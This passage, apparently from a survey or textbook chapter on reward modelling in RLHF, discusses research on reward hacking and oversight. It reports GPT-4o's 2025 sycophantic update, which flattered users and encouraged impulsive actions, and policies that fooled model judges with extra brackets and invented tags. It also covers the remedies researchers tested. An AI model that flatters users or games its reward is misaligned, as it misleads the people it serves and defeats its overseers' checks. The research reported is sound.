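On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model in its chatbot ChatGPT, after changing the rewards used to train the model. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on 27 April by changing the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

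In that first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their feedback probably amplified the shift.

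OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Such trials are judged partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also used in training, so behaviour that this feedback overrates will tend to pass. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

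OpenAI published no measurements of reward during training, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o went past a peak like the one in Gao's curves. The new mixture of rewards may have favoured flattery from the first step, in which case stopping earlier would only have made the fault milder. Gao and colleagues did not test this kind of failure, in which the feedback people give differs from what is good for them.

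OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committing to block releases over behaviour problems, even when the metrics look good.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

The KL penalty is the oldest remedy, but Gao and colleagues found that it had little more effect than stopping training early. In their experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, with or without a penalty. The penalty also widened the gap between the learned and gold scores. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

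Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a clearer benefit. They compared the KL penalty with gradient regularisation, which penalises the policy when a small change in its weights would change the reward sharply. The idea is that exploits tend to be narrow peaks in the learned reward, such as odd formatting that happens to score highly, while good answers remain good when the wording changes a little.

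The table gives results for two tasks. In the first, a language model supplied the preferences, and the same model judged how often each policy's responses beat the reference responses. In the second, a small language model that could see the correct answer marked answers to school maths problems, and the researchers measured true accuracy. The policies had 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Following instructions, win rate | Maths with a model as judge, accuracy |
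|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% |
| No limit | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 67.8% |

Without a limit, the maths policy collapsed. In these judge experiments, policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The KL penalty prevented the collapse, so it is worth having when a reward is this easy to fool. But when a fixed rule checked the answers of a smaller policy, the penalty lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%, because it also held back useful learning. *Gradient Regularization* tests each method with one run at the sizes in the table. Its theory assumes continuous actions, which text doesn't have. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a broad region where the reward is wrong throughout.

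They also tried replacing the fixed starting policy in the KL penalty with the current policy at regular intervals. On Reddit summaries, this raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate, measured by a gold model, from 62.2% to 78.1%. In theory, repeated resets lead to the same best policy as a weaker penalty, but no fixed penalty they tried did as well. The result therefore depends on how the policy changes during training, as well as on how far it ends up from the starting policy.

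Two other studies describe the limits of the penalty. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a model on an exploitable grader, not a reward model learned from people. A stronger KL penalty reduced the exploitation, but mostly by keeping the model from changing, since accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits the damage a bad reward can do but doesn't improve the reward. Some recent large-scale training on reasoning tasks omits the penalty, although the rewards in those tasks often come from fixed rules.

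Stopping early has the same limitation, and it also requires knowing when to stop. The learned reward can't be used to decide this, because it keeps rising. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward hacking to choose the stopping point. With GPT-4 as the judge, this worked better than a KL penalty for training a 7-billion-parameter model. The benefit depends on the detector recognising the exploit. A detector that favoured agreement, as GPT-4o's users did, would not have stopped that update.

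### Asking several reward models

Using several reward models can help if they disagree about an exploit. Suppose three models score one response 5, 5 and 5, and another 9, 5 and 1. Both responses average 5, but their lowest scores are 5 and 1, so a policy trained on the lowest score avoids the response the models disagree on. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) calls the general principle pessimism, which means assigning a lower reward where the reward model is uncertain.

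An ensemble of reward models fails when all its members make the same mistake. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which ensembles worked better if their members were pretrained separately than if they shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. Even the separately pretrained ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members had some failures in common.

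Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested ensembles of the reward models from successive rounds of training. With models of 70 million parameters, averaging their scores was not significantly better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, both averaging and taking the lowest score worked much better, so ensembles may be worth the extra computation only if their members are capable.

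### Collecting fresh labels

Labelling the policy's new outputs can correct the learned reward. In Atari, collecting human answers during training closed loopholes that agents exploited when the reward model was frozen. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit for language models. If k rounds of labelling divide the distance d equally, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score rises by βd log k compared with a single round. Since log k is 0.69 for two rounds, 1.10 for three and 1.39 for four, each extra round adds less than the one before.

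Wolf and colleagues ran this experiment over four rounds, again with a gold model in place of people. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model compared the answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats, and ended below the starting policy's. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at large distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every training setup they tried.

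Two choices mattered most. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest labels or a sample of them. Restarting the policy from its original version in every round lost the progress it had made, but was safer than continuing with the previous policy, which had often learned exploits that later training couldn't undo.

The averages also showed only part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of learned and gold rewards and found that in every round the two diverged again as the policy moved far from its starting point. Errors among the highest-scoring outputs affect training most but barely change an average.

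In these simulations, fresh labels make the reward model more accurate because they come from the gold model, which defines the true reward. Fresh human labels do so only if people can recognise the exploit and dislike it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings were feedback on a model's actual answers, but OpenAI believes they helped make GPT-4o more sycophantic.

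## How later preference modelling responded to these failures

A learned reward can fail because it was trained on too few human judgements, because the people judging couldn't tell good work from bad, or because nobody tested it on the behaviour it would have to score. Later work on language models mostly addresses one of these problems at a time. This work includes batched collection and models of disagreement between annotators, both covered earlier.

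### Pretraining on rankings that already exist

Comparisons collected for a single project are expensive, but people already rank text on the internet. Stack Exchange and Reddit users vote on answers and comments, and Wikipedia editors undo vandalism. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained reward models on these records before fitting the models to a new task. This stage, called preference-model pretraining, follows ordinary language pretraining and uses millions of pairs, while the final fit needs only thousands or tens of thousands.

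The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus a term that teaches the network to imitate the better text in each pair. The researchers also replaced each ranking of a popular answer A above a less popular answer B with two new pairs. In one, A labelled "good" should outscore A labelled "bad". In the other, B labelled "bad" should outscore B labelled "good". Compared with plain rankings, this raised accuracy after the final fit by about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs from the new task and 2 points with 5,000. The researchers suspect that a model pretrained on a ranking learns a rigid order, which it has to unlearn when the new task orders texts differently. An experiment on synthetic data appeared to confirm this.

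They tested the extra stage on seven datasets, including the summary comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. With 500 pairs from the new task, it significantly improved average accuracy in models above about 1 billion parameters and made no apparent difference to smaller ones. The large models gained less with 5,000 pairs. Existing rankings can therefore replace some new human judgements, which matters most to a project that can collect only a few. General-purpose robot reward models similarly save human effort by learning from recordings made for other purposes.

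How much comparisons help depends on the task. Askell and colleagues also trained models only to imitate the better text in each pair. Models trained on comparisons did much better than these when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries, but only about as well when an answer was simply right or wrong, such as a Python function that passes or fails its tests.

Votes on a website measure what its readers liked, so a reward model pretrained on those votes may start with a bias toward their tastes, and 500 answers may be too few to correct it. Accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't show whether this bias harms a policy trained with the model. Askell and colleagues expected policies to improve roughly in proportion to the ability of the preference model, but the connection was looser in later experiments, described below.

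### Training the policy directly on comparisons

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

As before, ρ is the starting model and β is the size of the penalty. Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible output, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

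r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because there are far too many possible texts. But both outputs in a comparison respond to the same passage x, so they share the same Z(x), and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards. The unknown term therefore cancels. Writing h(y) for β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)], the probability of preferring A is

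P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(h(A) − h(B)))]

Everything in this formula comes from the policy and the starting model. Training adjusts the policy to minimise −log P for the outputs people chose, without using reinforcement learning or generating new outputs.

The earlier example with two outputs shows that this recovers the reward. Output A had a starting probability of 0.9 and a reward of 0, and B had a starting probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1. At β = 1, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.768 and B a probability of 0.232. So h(A) is log(0.768/0.9) = −0.16 and h(B) is log(0.232/0.1) = 0.84, and they differ by exactly 1, like the original rewards.

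Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. In a sentiment task with a known true reward, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the starting model, even when PPO trained on the true reward. That version of PPO had no learned reward model whose errors could hold it back, so DPO's advantage over it must come from easier optimisation.

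DPO does not correct wrong labels. It fits the same formula to the same human judgements, so if labelers picked whichever summary copied the most, the policy would learn to copy. Unlike the method Christiano and colleagues used, its standard loss also makes no allowance for random answers, so a single mistaken label can still produce an arbitrarily large loss.

It doesn't remove distribution shift either. The standard procedure collects comparisons of the starting model's outputs, but not the trained policy's. For the Reddit summaries, the comparisons came from a different model, though a similarly trained one. The loss also constrains only the difference between h(A) and h(B). If training halves the probability of the preferred text and quarters that of the rejected one, the difference grows by β log 2 and the loss falls, even though the policy now produces the preferred text less often.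 The lost probability goes to other texts, possibly including ones nobody has judged.

Over-optimisation also remains possible. If people always prefer A to B, the loss keeps falling as the probability of B approaches zero, however large β is. Rafailov and colleagues saw a slight decline late in training on a dialogue task and left open the question of whether it was over-optimisation. The 2024 study of direct alignment algorithms described in the previous section found the same rise and fall for DPO as for reinforcement learning.

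In a sense, a policy trained this way still contains a reward model, since h(y) assigns a score to any text. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, tests these implicit rewards alongside ordinary reward models.

### Helping people judge work they can't assess alone

None of this helps if the people answering can't tell which output is better. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, in which trained agents help people judge. People first train an agent, A₁, on a task they can judge unaided. A₁ then helps them judge a second agent, A₂, on a harder task, and A₂ can later help them judge A₃.

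In one of its examples, the final agent writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take a person far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, track how the characters develop and check the grammar. Each of these jobs is narrower than writing a novel, and people can judge the results directly. In another example, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, and a second agent reviews it.

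The proposal depends on judging work being easier than doing it, which the paper supports with an analogy from computer science. Finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once and returns to the start can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed route is quick. The difference may be smaller in many real tasks. For example, a flaw in an experiment can be as hard to spot as the experiment was to design.

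The person also has to split the judgement into parts without leaving anything out. If no assistant checks whether the novel's ending makes sense, the author agent can write a worse ending to do better on what the assistants do check. One agent could propose the parts and another could look for gaps. The paper leaves open whether an assistant's mistakes grow from one level to the next or training can reduce them.

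McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, measured one level of such assistance at OpenAI. They used human feedback to train language models to critique code, then gave the critiques to human contractors reviewing code that contained naturally occurring errors made by language models. Evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than contractors working alone. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless", though most of that data was unrelated to code.

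Critics sometimes report bugs that don't exist, which could mislead a reviewer. Teams of a contractor and a critic caught about as many bugs as critics alone but reported fewer imaginary ones, so the person in this test helped mostly by rejecting false alarms. Critiques have also helped people review prose. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an experiment in which people who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries.

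*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides some evidence on the example of the research paper. In the study, 45 scientists assessed human and machine reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The top-rated human reviewer's criticisms were correct 92.3% of the time, and those of the three language models were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often. However, the models' correct criticisms were more significant than the human reviewer's. An assistant like this would point people to important flaws they might have missed, but more of its objections would be mistaken, and rejecting those takes some of the expertise the assistant is meant to replace.

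*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tried a second level of critique, in which people judged critiques of a model's answers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, correctly answered 46.1% of maths questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, and people answering unaided did worse. People reached the right answer 53.1% of the time when they critiqued the model's answers, and 56.3% when they judged critiques of those answers. The gains are modest, and some of them may come from seeing more attempts at the problem. People were still wrong on more than 40% of the questions, so labels made this way would contain many mistakes.

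### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Researchers usually test a reward model by training a policy on it. This is slow, and the result can be misleading. A good reward looks bad if the learning algorithm fails to optimise it. It is also possible for a bad reward to look good. For example, suppose an agent can reach A, B or C, and the user prefers them in that order, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so it seems fine, but if something blocks the way to A, it goes to C instead of B.

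Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, to compare a learned reward with the true one directly. EPIC first removes potential shaping, which doesn't affect the best policy. It replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

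where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If somebody adds shaping γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the extra terms cancel exactly, so all rewards that differ only by shaping come out the same. EPIC then calculates the correlation c between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, and defines the distance as √((1 − c)/2). The correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward has no effect. Identical rewards have a distance of 0 and opposite ones a distance of 1, while a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.22.

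A small distance limits how much true reward a policy can lose by optimising the learned reward, even in an environment with different dynamics. But the limit grows as the best policies make transitions that are rarer in the chosen collection. At γ = 0.99, the limit also multiplies the distance by at least 1,600 times the typical size of the reward, so it is of little use unless the distance is tiny.

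The practical results are more encouraging. Gleave and colleagues used a maze in which an agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned several rewards from synthetic data and measured each one's distance from the true reward. They then trained new agents on each learned reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table shows the distances, measured on three collections of transitions, and the true reward the new agents earned. Numbers closer to zero are better.

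| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Result, original maze | Result, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned by inverse reinforcement learning | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

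The distance correctly predicted that the reward from inverse reinforcement learning would train poor agents. The policy trained alongside that reward earned −5.4, so testing only that policy would have missed the problem, as it did in the experiments by McKinney and colleagues.

The researchers designed the Mirage reward to break their method, EPIC. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random movement and an expert are both unlikely to reach that spot, so transitions collected from either give Mirage an excellent score. A mixture of the two exposes the flaw because it gets around the wall and then strays from the expert's path. Like a set of held-out comparisons, EPIC can therefore miss a loophole if its transitions don't include the behaviour a policy will discover.

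EPIC also needs the true reward, so it is mostly limited to simulators. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in for that reward on a large set of human data, or looking for groups of reward models that different methods agree on. Experience with ensembles suggests being cautious about such agreement, since reward models can share a mistake.

### What benchmark scores predict

For text, researchers usually test reward models on choices with a known answer, but a high score doesn't guarantee a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse policies after training.

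*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have trained on them. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. One part of the test uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

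The researchers then tested whether the benchmark scores predict how well reward models do at best-of-n selection. For each prompt from seven other tests, 113 reward models each picked one of 16 responses. The correlation between the models' benchmark scores and the quality of the responses they picked was 0.87.

The scores were a much weaker guide to reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3, with PPO, starting from an average of 54.1 on nine tasks. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies, with averages close to the 60.3 of a Tulu model trained with DPO. Reward models did much worse if they were built from a different model than the policy or trained on a different mix of prompts, even when they topped the benchmark. The researchers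 therefore advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own policy, instead of downloading the finished model.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of two scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the gap between them. If a policy writes two outputs with equal probability, the gradient, which determines the size of a training step, is 0.25 times the difference in their rewards. When one reward model scores the better output 1 and the worse one 0, and another scores them 0.01 and 0, both rank the outputs correctly, but the second gives a gradient 100 times smaller.

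*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) generalises this using the variance of the reward over the outputs a policy is likely to write. It proves a lower bound on the time needed to improve a policy. The bound scales as variance^(−1/3), so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times larger. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant isn't a complete fix, because a reward model may clearly separate outputs that the policy almost never writes while giving nearly equal scores to the ones it does write.

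They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and other texts. They made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order, so it was 100% accurate. They then put all six models' scores on a common scale. The squeezed model had a variance of 0.11, and training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the learned models. Those had variances of 0.31 to 0.63, but ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own outputs correctly. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward even worked better than training on the true reward.

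Across these reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one pass, while accuracy on the policy's own outputs correlated at −0.28. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, and they don't claim that accuracy hurts. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because with an inaccurate reward the gains level off sooner and the true reward may start to fall.

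Since reward variance depends on what the policy writes, the best reward model can differ from one policy to another. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with four public reward models and several starting policies. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in learned reward for every policy, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise as much.

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. This may partly explain why RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-n results much better than PPO results.

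### Written reasons, rubrics and automatic checks

An ordinary reward model produces a number without reasons. A language model can instead write an assessment before giving its verdict, which lets it work through a calculation or check a claim. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, calls such judges generative reward models. Some benchmarks test the assessments as well as the verdicts.

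The scores of 2025 models on RewardBench 2 suggest where this helps.

| Model | Type | Overall | Maths | Staying on topic | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | Ordinary reward model | 84.1 | 77.6 | 98.4 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model as judge | 79.5 | 89.8 | 80.5 | 61.9 |

Gemini was far better at maths, where a judge can work out the answer, and far worse at detecting responses that had drifted off topic. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning, because Gemini is also better at maths than a model with 8 billion parameters. Malik and colleagues found that ordinary reward models also inherit such strengths from the models they are built on. Those built on Qwen 2.5, which is strong at maths, beat reward models ten times their size on the maths part of the test.

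A judge's verdict also depends on its instructions. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 which summary covered the important points better, it preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 47% of the time. When they also asked it to consider which was more concise, it favoured DPO's 54% of the time, closer to the 58% among human judges.

A rubric lists what a good response must do, so people can inspect and correct these criteria instead of inferring them from thousands of comparisons. But a policy can neglect anything the list leaves out, which is the same problem of incomplete judgement that arises in recursive reward modelling. Even a complete list may not be enough. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) sorts the errors of rubric-based judges on RewardBench 2 by type and includes a category for errors that the rubric didn't cause.

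When a program can check the answer, the reward is called verifiable and no judge is needed. RewardBench 2 tests precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The ordinary reward model in the table picked the right response only 66% of the time on this part, while a one-line program can check that constraint without error. In the maths experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, a policy trained without limits, using a language model's marks as the reward, fell to 1.9% accuracy, although the judge was given the correct answers. A smaller policy trained on a fixed rule reached 52.1%.

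But a program checks only the constraint it was written to check, so an empty response would pass a test for avoiding the letter u. Malik and colleagues therefore read each example to make sure that following the constraint hadn't spoiled the response.

### Where people still make the comparisons

Malik and colleagues deliberately avoided using human preferences between responses as labels, because such preferences are subjective. They labelled their benchmark by other means, though people still had to do some of the work.

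| Part of RewardBench 2 | What separates good responses from bad | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | A program checks the constraint | Checked that the response was otherwise sound |
| Maths | A majority vote among answers | Verified every example |
| Factual accuracy | Two language models have to agree | Spot-checked examples |
| Safety | GPT-4o applies written rubrics | Verified every example |
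| Staying on topic | Altered prompts produce the bad responses | Checked the method |
| Several right answers | The question itself | Wrote the examples with help from AI models |

Human preferences are still used in training where quality is partly a matter of taste, as with the user ratings behind the GPT-4o update and the expert's comparisons in CLIFT. For TrustRoboReward, a language model made the comparisons, and people handled only the few groups of videos that it couldn't rank consistently.

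Sending only the hard cases to people makes sense if people judge them better than the model does. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this with paid raters recruited online. The model was more accurate than people, whether or not they had assistance, when its confidence was high, but people were more accurate when its confidence was low. Combining their judgements could therefore be more accurate than using either alone.
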